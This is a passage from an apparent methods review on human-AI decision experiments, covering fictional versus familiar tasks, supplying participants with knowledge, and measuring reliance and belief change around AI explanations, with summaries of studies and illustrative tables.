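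Replacing the AI with a researcher also replaces participants' beliefs about AI with their beliefs about human advisers. One participant in the alien clinic wanted to trust the researcher's judgement but hesitated because the advice seemed to contradict the training examples, which is how people think about a human adviser. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Bingjie Liu in which placebic explanations increased trust when they seemed to come from a person but not when they seemed to come from a machine. If that result holds, findings about explanations from an "alien researcher" may not apply when the same explanations are labelled as coming from an AI.

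### Control against realism

Researchers use fictional tasks to isolate the effect of the explanation. *Let's go to the Alien Zoo* argues that everyone is a novice at feeding aliens, which rules out misconceptions and prior beliefs about the subject. Lage and colleagues say that the ultimate goal is to help with real tasks, but that researchers who study such tasks must control for people's prior knowledge and assumptions.

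Random assignment already keeps participants' prior beliefs from biasing a comparison between two explanations, which weakens part of this argument. But a fictional task does make the results easier to interpret. When an explanation helps people with a fictional task, the benefit cannot have come from their knowledge of the subject, as it might in a real task. Scores also vary less when nobody is an expert. Shymanski and colleagues chose Social Security as a topic partly for this reason, after an earlier experiment with chess puzzles in which participants' prior knowledge varied more.

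Critics object that fictional tasks remove people's prior knowledge of the subject, which is what researchers most need to study. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) argues that familiarity with the subject seems to affect people's performance more than the choice of counterfactual explanation does, and concludes that researchers may be taking the wrong approach to users. A participant in a task set in an alien clinic cannot compare an explanation with existing knowledge of the disease, as a doctor does.

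One Alien Zoo experiment shows how this can affect a result. Some methods produce the counterfactual closest to the user's input, while others produce a plausible one that resembles real cases. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), people learned more from the closest ones. The paper notes that for a novice at the start of the game, any counterfactual is equally likely. People who cannot tell a plausible diet from an implausible one can hardly benefit from plausibility. A loan applicant might benefit, because she knows which changes to her finances are realistic.

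The three alien studies also do not address overreliance, because their models are right by definition. The model's output determines how the shubs do and whether an alien is sick, so a participant does best by believing everything she learns about the model. In real decisions, that strategy leads people to follow the model's errors. Nofshin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks in which people need the explanation and did not study overreliance.

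Explanations may also have more influence when people have few intuitions about the topic. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) found that counterfactual explanations of an AI's salary predictions changed what people believed about the causes of high salaries. The paper predicts, but did not test, an effect at least as large for topics that people know less about. If this is correct, a fictional task will tend to exaggerate how much an explanation changes people's minds.

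Giving people unfamiliar tasks has not made results consistent either. *Let's go to the Alien Zoo* contrasts its findings with those of Lim and colleagues (2009), whose participants studied how features called A, B and C led to outputs called a and b. What-if explanations did not help them. The Alien Zoo paper suggests that its own participants may have learned more because they had a goal and could try things out. If so, motivation and practice can affect results even when participants have no prior knowledge of the subject.

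### The same cases with familiar and unfamiliar names

Researchers can test whether results carry over between familiar and unfamiliar tasks by presenting the same cases under two sets of names. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) did this in four experiments with 720 people in total. In the familiar version, an app judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on weight, units of alcohol, duration of drinking, gender and whether the person had eaten. In the unfamiliar version, an app judged whether a chemical was safe to handle. Both versions used the same numbers and logic, but the unfamiliar one replaced units of alcohol with pH, and a full or empty stomach with a technical rating.

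Participants first saw 16 cases with the app's decision and an explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. Half the participants saw counterfactuals ("would have been over the limit, if she had drunk more") and half saw causal explanations ("was under the limit, because she drank little"). They then judged 16 new cases without the app. In two experiments they predicted its decision, and in the other two they decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. For each kind of judgement, the app was always right in one experiment and always wrong in the other, with the explanations reversed to match.

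Celar and Byrne counted a judgement as accurate if it matched the app's decision, even when the app was wrong. Guessing would match it half the time. The last two columns are estimates calculated from their averages.

| Judgement and subject | Matched an app that was right | Matched an app that was wrong | Pull of own beliefs | Pull of the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the app, alcohol | 66% | 42% | 12 points | 4 points |
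| Predicting the app, chemicals | 56% | 52% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Own decision, alcohol | 63% | 43% | 10 points | 3 points |
| Own decision, chemicals | 57% | 53% | 2 points | 5 points |

A participant's own beliefs about alcohol move her answers toward those of an app that is right and away from those of an app that is wrong. What she learned from the app moves her answers toward the app's in both cases. Half the difference between the two percentages therefore estimates the effect of her beliefs, and the distance of their average from 50% estimates the effect of what she learned. This assumes that the two effects add together and that the people in the separate experiments were alike.

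By these estimates, people learned about as much from the app in both subjects, which supports the defenders of fictional tasks. Counterfactuals led to better decisions than causal explanations in one of the four experiments, but the difference between them did not depend significantly on the subject in any of the four, which also supports the defenders. However, each group had only 40 to 49 people, so a moderate dependence could have gone unnoticed. Every group also saw explanations, so the app's influence may have come entirely from its decisions.

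Other results support the critics. With alcohol, people's own beliefs mattered about three times as much as anything they learned from the app, and a fictional task would have left those beliefs out. Familiarity also affected how helpful people found the explanations. They found them more helpful for alcohol than for chemicals when the app was right, but much less helpful when it was wrong, presumably because they could see that drinking less does not put anyone over the limit. They had no similar knowledge to help them spot a wrong claim about a chemical's rating.

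The chemical version was not completely free of intuitions. If participants had no relevant beliefs, reversing every decision should not have changed how often they matched the app, but in both pairs of experiments the rate fell by four points. This could be chance, but one feature was still called "exposure duration", and most people would guess that longer exposure to a chemical is more dangerous.

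Using a familiar subject created a different problem, because some people think nobody should drive after even one drink, whatever the law allows, and would answer "not drive" in every case. Celar and Byrne therefore excluded people with strong views on drink-driving or on handling chemicals from the two experiments about participants' own decisions, 49 from one and 59 from the other. The remaining participants had milder views than the public, so even the realistic version controlled for some beliefs by excluding people who held them.

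*Let's go to the Alien Zoo* also mentions an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2022) that compared a farming task with an abstract one. Performance followed similar patterns in both, but explanations did not improve it in either, so the experiment could not test whether a benefit from explanations would transfer between tasks.

Fictional tasks are best suited to measuring how easily people can read an explanation or learn a model's behaviour from it. They are poorly suited to measuring whether people will notice a model's mistakes. To study that in an invented world, experimenters would have to teach participants enough about the world to recognise mistakes, then let the model make some.

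## Giving participants a known amount of knowledge

An experimenter can supply intuitions instead of removing them. Participants start out knowing little about the task, and the experimenter randomly assigns the evidence or facts each one receives. If people who already know a lot about house prices make better use of an explanation, the reason could be their education or patience. Random assignment evens out such differences across the groups.

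### Evidence in the form of cards

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people for a card game. In each of 24 rounds, the participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, and the computer picked one card at random from the whole pile. Participants rated their confidence that it was red, from 0 to 100, and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's estimate of the chance of red and could revise both answers. They gained a point for a correct final guess and lost one for a wrong guess, and each point was worth £0.12 at the end.

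The cards determine what a rational participant should believe. Any participant who sees 14 red cards out of 21 and takes them for a fair sample should put the chance of red at about two-thirds. In every group, participants' first confidence ratings clustered around the share of red cards they had seen.

The AI's estimates were correct on average but coarse. When it gave 62%, for example, the pile could be either of two kinds, one with more than 62% red cards and one with less. Suppose the two kinds had 47 and 33 red cards (invented numbers). The AI could not tell them apart, but a participant's cards could help her do so, or mislead her.

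Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez controlled what participants knew by biasing which cards they saw. One group saw a fair sample. For a second group, the bias exaggerated the difference between the two kinds of pile. For a third, it reversed the difference, so that the redder pile tended to look less red. A fourth group had the same reversed bias but saw corrected AI estimates. To correct them, the researchers had 302 of the 703 people play with the reversed bias and recorded how red the piles really were for each combination of human and AI confidence.

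The aim was to vary how well the person's confidence aligned with the AI's. If both are at least as confident of red in one situation as in another, red should be at least as likely in the first. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this rule in the data. An error of 0.20 means that red was 20 percentage points less likely in one situation than in another, even though the person and the AI were both at least as confident of red in the first. The card counts below are estimates for the two invented piles, based on the paper's sampling rule.

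| Cards shown | Red cards seen, pile with 47 red | Red cards seen, pile with 33 red | Maximum alignment error | People analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | about 15 | about 11 | 0.06 | 79 |
| Exaggerated | about 19 | about 5 | 0.10 | 85 |
| Reversed, AI corrected | about 10 | about 16 | 0.12 | 91 |
| Reversed | about 10 | about 16 | 0.20 | 85 |

A guess counted as good if it matched the pile's majority colour. After a bad first guess, people in the fair and exaggerated groups switched to the good colour at least 15 percentage points more often than people in the reversed group. In some kinds of round, however, the AI also led people in these two groups to abandon good first guesses. Correcting the AI's estimates raised the share of good final guesses by only about two percentage points. The evidence for this gain was strong after good first guesses but weak after bad ones.

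Alignment may not fully explain the 15-point gap. In theory, poor alignment limits the best score a sensible player can reach, but Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that this limit barely differed between the groups. The groups also made their bad first guesses in different rounds. Suppose the AI gives 46% for a pile with 37 red cards. Someone in the reversed group typically sees about six red cards and guesses black, and the AI's estimate supports that mistake. Someone in the exaggerated group sees about 17 and guesses red. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how often the AI disagreed with a bad guess. The measured alignment is also uncertain. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), which reuses the data, notes that noise in people's reports of their own confidence can change it.

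In the game, the AI gave a confidence value without any reasons, but a study of explanations could use the same card setup. Suppose the AI bases its estimate on its own sample from the pile, and half of the participants see an explanation that shows which cards it counted. These participants should give the estimate little extra weight if the AI counted mostly cards they had already seen, and more if it counted different ones. The experimenter could calculate the best answer in both cases and check whether the explanation moved participants towards it.

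### Information the AI does not have

Real decision-makers often know something that is missing from the data. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, reproduced this situation with the income task. Their 72 participants saw eight attributes of each person. The AI used all eight for half of the participants, but for the other half it left out marital status, which the screen marked as "extra information for you".

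The extra information did not significantly change how often participants switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed with it, or delegated to the AI when its answer was hidden (*p* = 0.79). It also did not significantly change how their final accuracy compared with the AI's. On average, participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time.

This is weak evidence against private information in general, because withholding marital status barely reduced the AI's accuracy. It was the most important single attribute, but accuracy on a random sample of cases fell only from 84% to 83% without it, evidently because the other seven attributes carried most of the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that the more the person's information overlaps with the AI's, the narrower the range of AI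 ability at which the two together can beat either alone. Experimenters should therefore choose what to withhold by how much it adds to the information the AI still has. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), a study of house prices, chose the features to hide from its AI by how well each predicted the price on its own, so they too may have added little to the remaining features.

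Zhang and colleagues also tested feature attributions, which improved neither people's sense of when to trust the AI nor their accuracy. But only nine people saw these explanations, and all nine worked with the AI that used every attribute. The experiment therefore did not test whether an explanation helps someone who knows a fact that the AI lacks.

A photograph was more useful than marital status. In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022) asked people to estimate the prices of 15 houses in California. The AI used each house's street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. All participants saw these details, and one group also saw a photograph of the house, which they knew the AI had not used. Participants estimated each price, saw the AI's estimate with a range of uncertainty, and then adjusted their own. The researchers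 analysed data from 101 of the 120 people recruited, excluding those who entered impossible prices and other outliers.

| Average error | Without photograph (53 people) | With photograph (48 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |

People with the photograph beat the AI by about $15,000 per house, which is complementary performance. Those without it did not significantly beat the AI. The photograph cut people's error by about $51,000 when they worked alone but by only $12,000 when they had the AI's estimate, so the estimate made up for most of what people without the photograph were missing.

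Hemmer and colleagues did not test explanations, but they suggest how an explanation could help. A participant who sees a large garden might raise the AI's estimate, unless a feature attribution shows that the estimate is already higher because the house is on an expensive street. She would then know whether the estimate already reflects information she thought only she had.

This design controls what participants can see, but not what they know. Two participants who look at the same photograph will draw different conclusions if only one of them knows how much a swimming pool adds to a home's price in Los Angeles. A card or a stated fact gives the experimenter more control over what each participant believes.

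### Teaching facts and rules

Zhang and colleagues supplied facts as well. The screen showed, beside each attribute, how many people out of ten with that value earned more than $50,000, for instance five out of ten for executives and managers. Participants also practised on 20 cases with feedback. The facts came from the AI's training data, so they gave participants no information that the AI lacked. The cases on which the AI was unsure were also harder for people, so participants had little chance to correct it. Byun and Wilder analysed this problem of shared errors.

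Two reports on lending differ on whether giving people knowledge improves their decisions. In *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (2022), people without expertise used a simulator to invest in peer-to-peer loans, which individuals make to one another through a website. They had help from an AI assistant, and some also had access to knowledge that expert decision-makers had identified as relevant. Those with the knowledge trusted the assistant less and relied on it less when it was wrong, but their overall investing performance was no better. Dikmen's *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which 60 people either had such knowledge on a separate display, had it built into the AI assistant, or did not have it. Those with the knowledge again relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but they also performed better.

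The finding that both share is more useful for studying explanations, since task knowledge should let people catch the AI's errors. Unchanged performance could mean that people also rejected more good advice, or that the errors they avoided were too few or too minor to affect their returns.

Other experimenters have taught people about the AI instead of the task. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), workers on a simulated assembly line decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. A random rule determined which objects were defective, so nobody had prior expertise. For each object, the worker could accept Marvin's advice, which earned 4 cents if right and cost 16 cents if wrong, or press a button that supplied the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid off only where Marvin was right more than 80% of the time.

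Marvin's errors followed a hidden rule, such as failing on every small circle, and workers had to work out the rule from feedback. Many did so, but slowly: one worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and took about half the session to realise that colour was irrelevant. Workers earned more when one combination of two features described the errors than when two such combinations did, and they generally earned less when objects had more visible features.

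Noise made learning harder. When Marvin erred 15% of the time outside the rule and was right 15% of the time inside it, workers chose the better action only about half the time and hardly improved. The payoffs may have contributed, because accepting outside the rule then earned an average of 1 cent, so a worker who always pressed the button lost little. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam. This probably also removed some honest workers who never found the rule, so the results may overstate how well a typical worker learns.

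Telling participants where an AI fails spares them a slow search for its failures. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested 225 people on fake reviews, satellite images and birds. Participants judged 30 cases and were told that the AI was 90% accurate. Ten of the cases were of types on which the AI did much worse, and one group saw the AI's accuracy for that type beside each of these ten. These descriptions could raise participants' accuracy by helping them correct some of the AI's errors on the ten marked cases and by leading them to follow the AI more on the other 20. The benefit depended on whether the failures were already obvious and whether participants could find the right answer once they knew the AI was probably wrong.

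Participants in the assembly-line task only needed to know when to distrust the AI, Marvin, because they could press a button to get the right answer. But someone who learns that an AI often misidentifies a type of bird still has to identify the bird themselves.

### Crossing knowledge with explanations

A researcher can test whether an explanation works through people's knowledge by varying both the explanation and the knowledge. Suppose participants judge from a recipe whether a pottery glaze will crack in the kiln. Half learn, correctly, that more of a certain additive makes cracking more likely, and half learn the opposite. A random half of each group also sees a bar chart of how the AI used each ingredient. The AI is right 80% of the time, and some of its errors come from treating the additive as if it made cracking less likely.

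Without the AI, people with the true fact score 70% and people with the false fact score 50%. When they see the AI's prediction but no chart, both groups follow the AI half the time they disagree with it, whether or not it is right. The table gives invented results for two ways people might respond to the chart.

| Fact taught | No chart | Chart, if people check it against the fact | Chart, if people just follow the AI more |
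|---|---|---|---|
| True | 75% | 82% | 78% |
| False | 65% | 60% | 74% |

If people check the chart against what they learned, the chart raises accuracy by 7 points for those who learned the true fact, because they notice when the AI has the additive's effect backwards. It lowers accuracy by 5 points for those who learned the false fact, because they reject good predictions that contradict it. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 12 points. Averaged over everyone, the chart adds 1 point, so a researcher who didn't know what participants believed would conclude that it hardly works.

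The last column assumes that the chart makes people follow the AI in 80% of disagreements instead of half. The gain is then 3 points with the true fact and 9 with the false one, because misinformed people have more to gain from copying a better judge. The interaction is 6 points in the opposite direction, so its sign helps to distinguish checking from compliance. An interaction near zero is ambiguous, since people may do some of both. The researcher should then count overrides of right and wrong advice separately. Compliance reduces both kinds of override in both groups, whereas checking adds overrides of wrong advice among people given the true fact and overrides of right advice among people given the false one.

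Adding a third group that learns an irrelevant fact would show whether the true fact helps, the false one hurts, or both. The second theorem of Chacha Chen and colleagues implies that the chart should not help this group recognise errors, although it could still make them more compliant.

Detecting an interaction requires a large sample. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points and each of the four cells has 50 people, the standard error of the interaction is about 3.4 points, twice that of the chart's average effect. A sample of this size can reliably detect the 12-point interaction but not the 6-point one. With nine people per cell, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the standard error would be 8 points.

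Some real experiments come close to this design. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* had people estimate house prices with one of two AI models, chosen to differ in how much they could add to human judgement. Each model came with no explanation, with SHAP scores, or with SHAP scores plus highlights on the features that gave the model information people lacked. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reports that participants estimated all 12 prices alone and then revised them with the AI's help. Unlike the glaze experiment, this one varies what the AI contributes rather than what the person believes.

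*Knowing (Not) to Know* gives a reason to expect that the effect of explanations depends on what people already know. In two experiments, domain experts could delegate predictions to an AI. In half of the conditions, assigned at random, they received explanations of the AI's overall logic at the start. The explanations led experts to delegate more often and more effectively, mainly when the explanations revealed that the AI's logic differed from the experts' own. But the experts came with their own logic, so it was not randomly assigned as the explanations were.

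### Shallow, forgotten or disbelieved

Participants who have just been taught a fact know less about it than an expert does. A potter knows why an additive causes cracks, when it doesn't, and what else to look for. A participant who has only been told that the additive causes cracks can notice when an AI contradicts this, but not when the AI applies the rule to a case that an expert would treat as an exception. More teaching may not help much, as with the training on fake hotel reviews in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*.

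Participants may also forget the fact, or never believe it. Keeping it on the screen deals with forgetting, but makes the task more like following a manual. Disbelief is a bigger problem when the fact is false. Few people will accept that more education lowers income, so teaching a false fact requires a subject on which people have no opinion, such as an unfamiliar additive or a fictional task. If half of the participants ignore the false fact, the interaction shrinks even if everyone who believed it used it to check the chart. After the last case, the researcher can give participants a short quiz to see who remembers the fact, and ask what they think is true to see who believes it. But people who reject a false fact probably differ from people who reject a true one, so excluding those who fail would undo the random assignment, and the main comparison should include everyone.

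The hardest problem is that the lesson reveals what the study is about. Someone who learns a single fact about an additive and then sees a chart with a bar for that additive can guess that she is supposed to compare them. She may then override the AI whenever the two conflict because she thinks the researcher wants her to, which would produce the same interaction, in the same direction, as real checking. Researchers can make the purpose less obvious by teaching several facts, most of which never conflict with the AI, and can ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was testing. They can also pay for correct answers, so that participants earn less if they answer wrongly to please the researcher, although this won't deter someone who believes the fact was a hint.

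## Measuring what participants believe before and during a decision

Participants may not believe a fact they are taught, so an experimenter has to measure what they believe. The questions about education and age in the income experiment measured beliefs about incomes in general, but not what a participant thought about a particular truck driver or whether she used her stated beliefs when she judged him.

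### A first answer and a revised one

The usual way to find out what she thinks about the driver is to have her judge him, show her the AI's prediction, and let her answer again. If her first answer matched the AI's, her final answer reveals little, because she may have followed the AI or just kept her own view. If they differed, in a two-way choice, one of them was right. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, set out the four possible outcomes, following a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues:

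| After a disagreement | She switches to the AI's answer | She keeps her own answer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| She was right | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

Relative AI reliance is the share of top-row cases in which she switches. Relative self-reliance is the share of bottom-row cases in which she keeps her answer. Someone who always ends up with the right answer scores 1 on both.

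Suppose a participant judges 50 profiles and disagrees with the AI on 20. The AI is right on 12 of these, and she switches to its answer on nine, so her relative AI reliance is 9/12, or 0.75. She is right on the other eight and keeps her answer on six, so her relative self-reliance is 6/8, also 0.75. She switches in 11 of the 20 disagreements, so her reliance in the ordinary sense is 55%.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance together help to identify compliance. If a participant adopted the AI's answer in a share *p* of disagreements, regardless of who was right, her relative AI reliance would be *p* and her relative self-reliance 1 − *p*, which sum to 1. An explanation that only made her more compliant would raise the first and lower the second by the same amount. A sum above 1 means that she switches to the AI's answer more often when the AI is right than when she is. She may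 do this without recognising any of the AI's errors, if she knows when her own answer was a guess.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was 0.3% to 32.9% higher with explanations that included examples than with feature attributions alone. Relative self-reliance was 0.8% to 19.8% lower with examples than with feature attributions or no explanation. Greater compliance would produce this pattern, but the intervals are too wide to show whether the two changes cancelled out.

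### How the first answer changes what follows

Giving a first answer may affect how people use the AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) summarises three earlier experiments. Fogliato and colleagues found that people who answered first agreed with the AI less often. Green and Chen found that answering first improved people's performance with the AI. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that design changes that included answering first reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked these changes less.

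Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, found no such reduction. When the AI was wrong, people who answered first gave its answer 59% of the time, compared with 58% for people who saw the advice immediately. But people who answered first also saw a different explanation, with reasons against their own answer. Buçinca and colleagues suspect this explanation was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of answering first.

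A first answer may also affect whether people read the explanation. Spillner and colleagues had 283 people predict whether Portuguese university students would drop out. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw advice from an AI that was 73% accurate. They spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases, and took about 46% less time to give a final answer when the AI agreed with them. Some explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the participants tested failed to follow it. In all of those trials, the AI had agreed with the participant's first answer.

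Participants who have already answered have little reason to read the AI's explanation when the AI agrees with them, so they may miss an explanation that would have revealed a shared mistake. But Spillner and colleagues analysed only people who answered first, so their data cannot show whether people who don't answer first read explanations more carefully.

After a few cases, the AI has already influenced people's first answers. Von Felten and colleagues noticed that repeated use of an AI could shift the answers people gave before seeing its advice on the next case. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, first answers improved over the 14 cases among people who then saw advice, but not among people without AI. First answers are therefore useful for measuring learning. But this influence also makes reliance harder to interpret, because someone who has learned to answer as the AI does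 will agree with it from the start and have fewer chances to switch.

Valerie Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting all the first answers before anyone saw the AI. But people may change their minds between the two rounds for reasons unrelated to the advice. A control group that judges every case twice without AI would show how often that happens.

### Probabilities before and after advice

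A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how sure the person is. Someone who is 51% sure that the truck driver earns more than $50,000 gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure, although a contrary prediction should affect them differently.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) measured how people's certainty changes after they receive advice from an AI. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the process behind the AI's advice.) They showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each photograph was over 21. An AI then said whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate. The bonus depended on one randomly chosen estimate, scored so that honest reporting gave the best chance of winning.

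If a probability above 50% counts as the answer "over 21", participants were right in 61.8% of cases before the advice and 66.2% after it. The AI was right in 76.3% of cases. Under the formula for blind following, participants would have made the same gain by adopting the AI's answer in about 30% of disagreements.

The probabilities show which participants changed their estimates. The table covers cases where the advice contradicted the participant. Its last column shows the estimate a participant would reach by applying Bayes' rule with the AI's accuracy, assuming her first estimate was exactly what she believed.

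| Estimated chance of "over 21" before advice | AI's advice | Average after advice | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (estimates of 0 to 10%) | Over 21 | 31.8% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | 69% |
| About 55% | Under 21 | About 47% | 23% |
| 97.6% (estimates of 90 to 100%) | Under 21 | 77.6% | 91% |

People who were nearly undecided changed their estimates too little, while people whose estimates were near 0% or 100% changed them too much. Extreme estimates therefore seem to overstate how sure people are. Careless use of the slider probably doesn't fully explain this, because people with extreme estimates hardly changed them when the AI agreed.

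Final answers alone would give a different impression. On average, people who began at 2.5% moved 29 points but still answered "under 21", while those who began at about 45% moved only eight points and changed their answer. Because these are averages, a few people may have reversed their view completely while most ignored the advice.

Kovach and colleagues did not test explanations. An experimenter could ask for another estimate after an explanation appears, much as Cohen and colleagues asked for a new answer at each stage of their puzzle study. But participants in the Kovach study already had to state 320 probabilities in about 40 minutes, and they typically spent four seconds on the first estimate for each face.

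### Feature weights before and after explanations

Someone's answers on many cases can reveal which features she uses, even if she can't name them. If she answers "above $50,000" more often for people who work long hours, other things being equal, a regression of her answers on the features will give hours a positive weight. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) used such weights in *Expl(AI)ned* to test whether explanations change people's beliefs.

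Their first experiment, with 607 lay people, was an investment game. Each participant could either keep 10 units of money or lend them to a borrower and end up with 20 units or nothing. She saw ten of the borrower's traits, such as patience, competitiveness and whether the borrower had older siblings. The borrowers were real people who had decided in an earlier study whether to repay.

The game had three stages, none of which included feedback:

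1. Participants judged ten borrowers without help.
2. They judged 20 new borrowers with an AI's predictions. One group also saw LIME scores for the ten traits.
3. They judged the first ten borrowers again, in a new order and without help.

Bauer and colleagues chose unintuitive traits so that people would have few beliefs about them, but participants still initially gave agreeableness the most weight. According to the LIME scores, agreeableness barely affected the AI's predictions, which depended most on competitiveness and patience.

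In the second stage, explanations moved the weights people gave to personality traits towards the AI's. They raised the weight on competitiveness by 240% and on patience by 95%, and lowered the weight on agreeableness by 45%. They also made people rely 27% less on the prediction itself.

However, weights measured while the AI is on the screen reflect how people use its prediction as well as what they believe. In the group that saw only predictions, the weights on all the traits shrank in the second stage. These people may still have believed that patient borrowers repay, because the prediction already took patience into account. The third stage, after the AI was gone, is more informative. People who had seen only predictions weighted the traits much as they had at the start, while people who had seen explanations had changed their weights. They had learned something from the explanations,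 true or false, that they went on using.

In the second experiment, 153 experts from the German property industry estimated listing prices for real apartments, with SHAP explanations for some of them. Bauer and colleagues used it to test whether the results held for experts and examine which beliefs changed. They conclude that lasting changes are subject to confirmation bias, meaning that people take in information more readily when it fits their beliefs. For example, an estate agent who overrates balconies might learn from an explanation that gives a balcony a large value and discount one that gives it none. Misconceptions can then persist and even accumulate. Bauer and colleagues also found that the changes in belief affected people's decisions in related areas.

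An experimenter who measures beliefs only at the start will miss these changes. But ten yes-or-no decisions are too few to estimate ten feature weights for one person, so Bauer and colleagues estimated average weights for whole groups. An average near zero could mean that nobody cares about a trait, or that half the group likes it and half dislikes it. A simple regression also misses beliefs about combinations, such as the belief that overtime matters only in jobs paid by the hour.

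### Thinking aloud

None of these measures records the person's reasons. Valerie Chen and colleagues had their 26 participants talk through their decisions in the second round, when the AI's predictions were on screen. Half of them judged incomes, and half read online biographies and chose the person's profession from five options. Eight of the 16 cases came with feature attributions, and the other eight came with similar examples and their true answers. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right on ten of the 16.

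The recordings revealed three routes to overriding the AI, which correspond to intuitions about the outcome, the features and the limitations of AI:

- The participant was sure of a different answer. One person reasoned that truck drivers who haul private goods are well paid because the job is tough, and decided to "ignore the AI prediction".
- The participant found a fault in the explanation. One biography described an "adjunct clinical lecturer", and a participant rejected the answer "professor" because the AI had picked up "university" but not "adjunct".
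- The participant saw a sign that the prediction was unreliable, for example that the AI had been wrong about both similar examples.

Participants working alone were correct on about 61% of the income cases and 60% of the biographies, and the AI was correct on 62.5% of each. The table shows how participants did with each kind of explanation. The last three columns group the cases by whether the participant's first-round answer and the AI's prediction were correct.

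| Task and explanation | Final accuracy | Only the AI was right: adopted its answer | Only the participant was right: kept the answer | Both were wrong: found the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, attributions | 60.6% | 12 of 17 | 6 of 14 | 1 of 25 |
| Incomes, examples | 71.1% | 12 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 6 of 21 |
| Biographies, attributions | 64.4% | 13 of 18 | 7 of 17 | 2 of 22 |
| Biographies, examples | 71.2% | 14 of 24 | 15 of 20 | 4 of 19 |

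With examples, people achieved complementary performance on both tasks. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, the third and fourth columns, capture only part of the advantage of examples over attributions. On the income task, examples led to 11 more right answers than attributions did, and five of these came from cases where the participant and the AI had both been wrong. The two measures ignore such cases, as well as those where both were right at first. In six of the latter, attributions led people to abandon a right answer.

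On biographies, examples raised relative self-reliance and lowered relative AI reliance, the reverse of what *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* found. The choice of examples may matter. Valerie Chen and colleagues note that an experiment by Wang and Yin, which used only examples the model had got right, found that examples had no advantage over feature attributions. Such examples cannot show participants that the model makes mistakes on similar cases.

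In the think-aloud study, that warning was very informative. The AI was wrong about both examples in 23 trials, and in all 23 it was also wrong about the case. Participants gave the right final answer in 20 of them. They needed little knowledge of incomes or professions for much of this benefit, because they could see the AI's errors by comparing its predictions with the examples' true answers on the screen. They did use task knowledge to check whether the examples were similar to the case.

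The recordings also show differences between decisions that look identical in a table of answers. With feature attributions, participants gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 18 cases. In eight of these, they said they had only a weak intuition, and in six they found the explanation convincing. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but still went with the AI.

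Thinking aloud probably makes people study the explanation more carefully than they otherwise would, and the reasons they give may not be the ones that influenced their decisions. They can also misjudge what helps them. Of the 11 participants who preferred feature attributions, seven did better with examples. The sample was also unusual, since 73% had graduate degrees and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning.

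Another reason to treat the accuracy figures with caution is that no participant saw predictions without explanations. Valerie Chen and colleagues conclude that feature attributions increased overreliance, but the predictions alone might have had the same effect.

### Predicting the answer instead of asking for it

If an AI could predict a user's first answer, it could respond to her beliefs without asking her to answer first. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 628 people, who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and the AI recommends Pilates. An ordinary explanation lists the reasons for Pilates. With a contrastive explanation, the user reads that many people would choose resistance training but that Pilates does more for flexibility.

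The rival answer came from a model of human choices. Buçinca and colleagues trained it on 100 choices that 20 people had made without help, so that it learned how much weight people give to a character's fitness, goals and preferences. In the experiment, participants judged five characters alone, 14 with the help assigned to their group, and five more alone. The scores on the last five, adjusted for the first five, show how much they had learned:

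| Help on the 14 middle cases | Right on the last five |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| AI with ordinary explanation | 39% |
| AI with contrast to a random answer | 41% |
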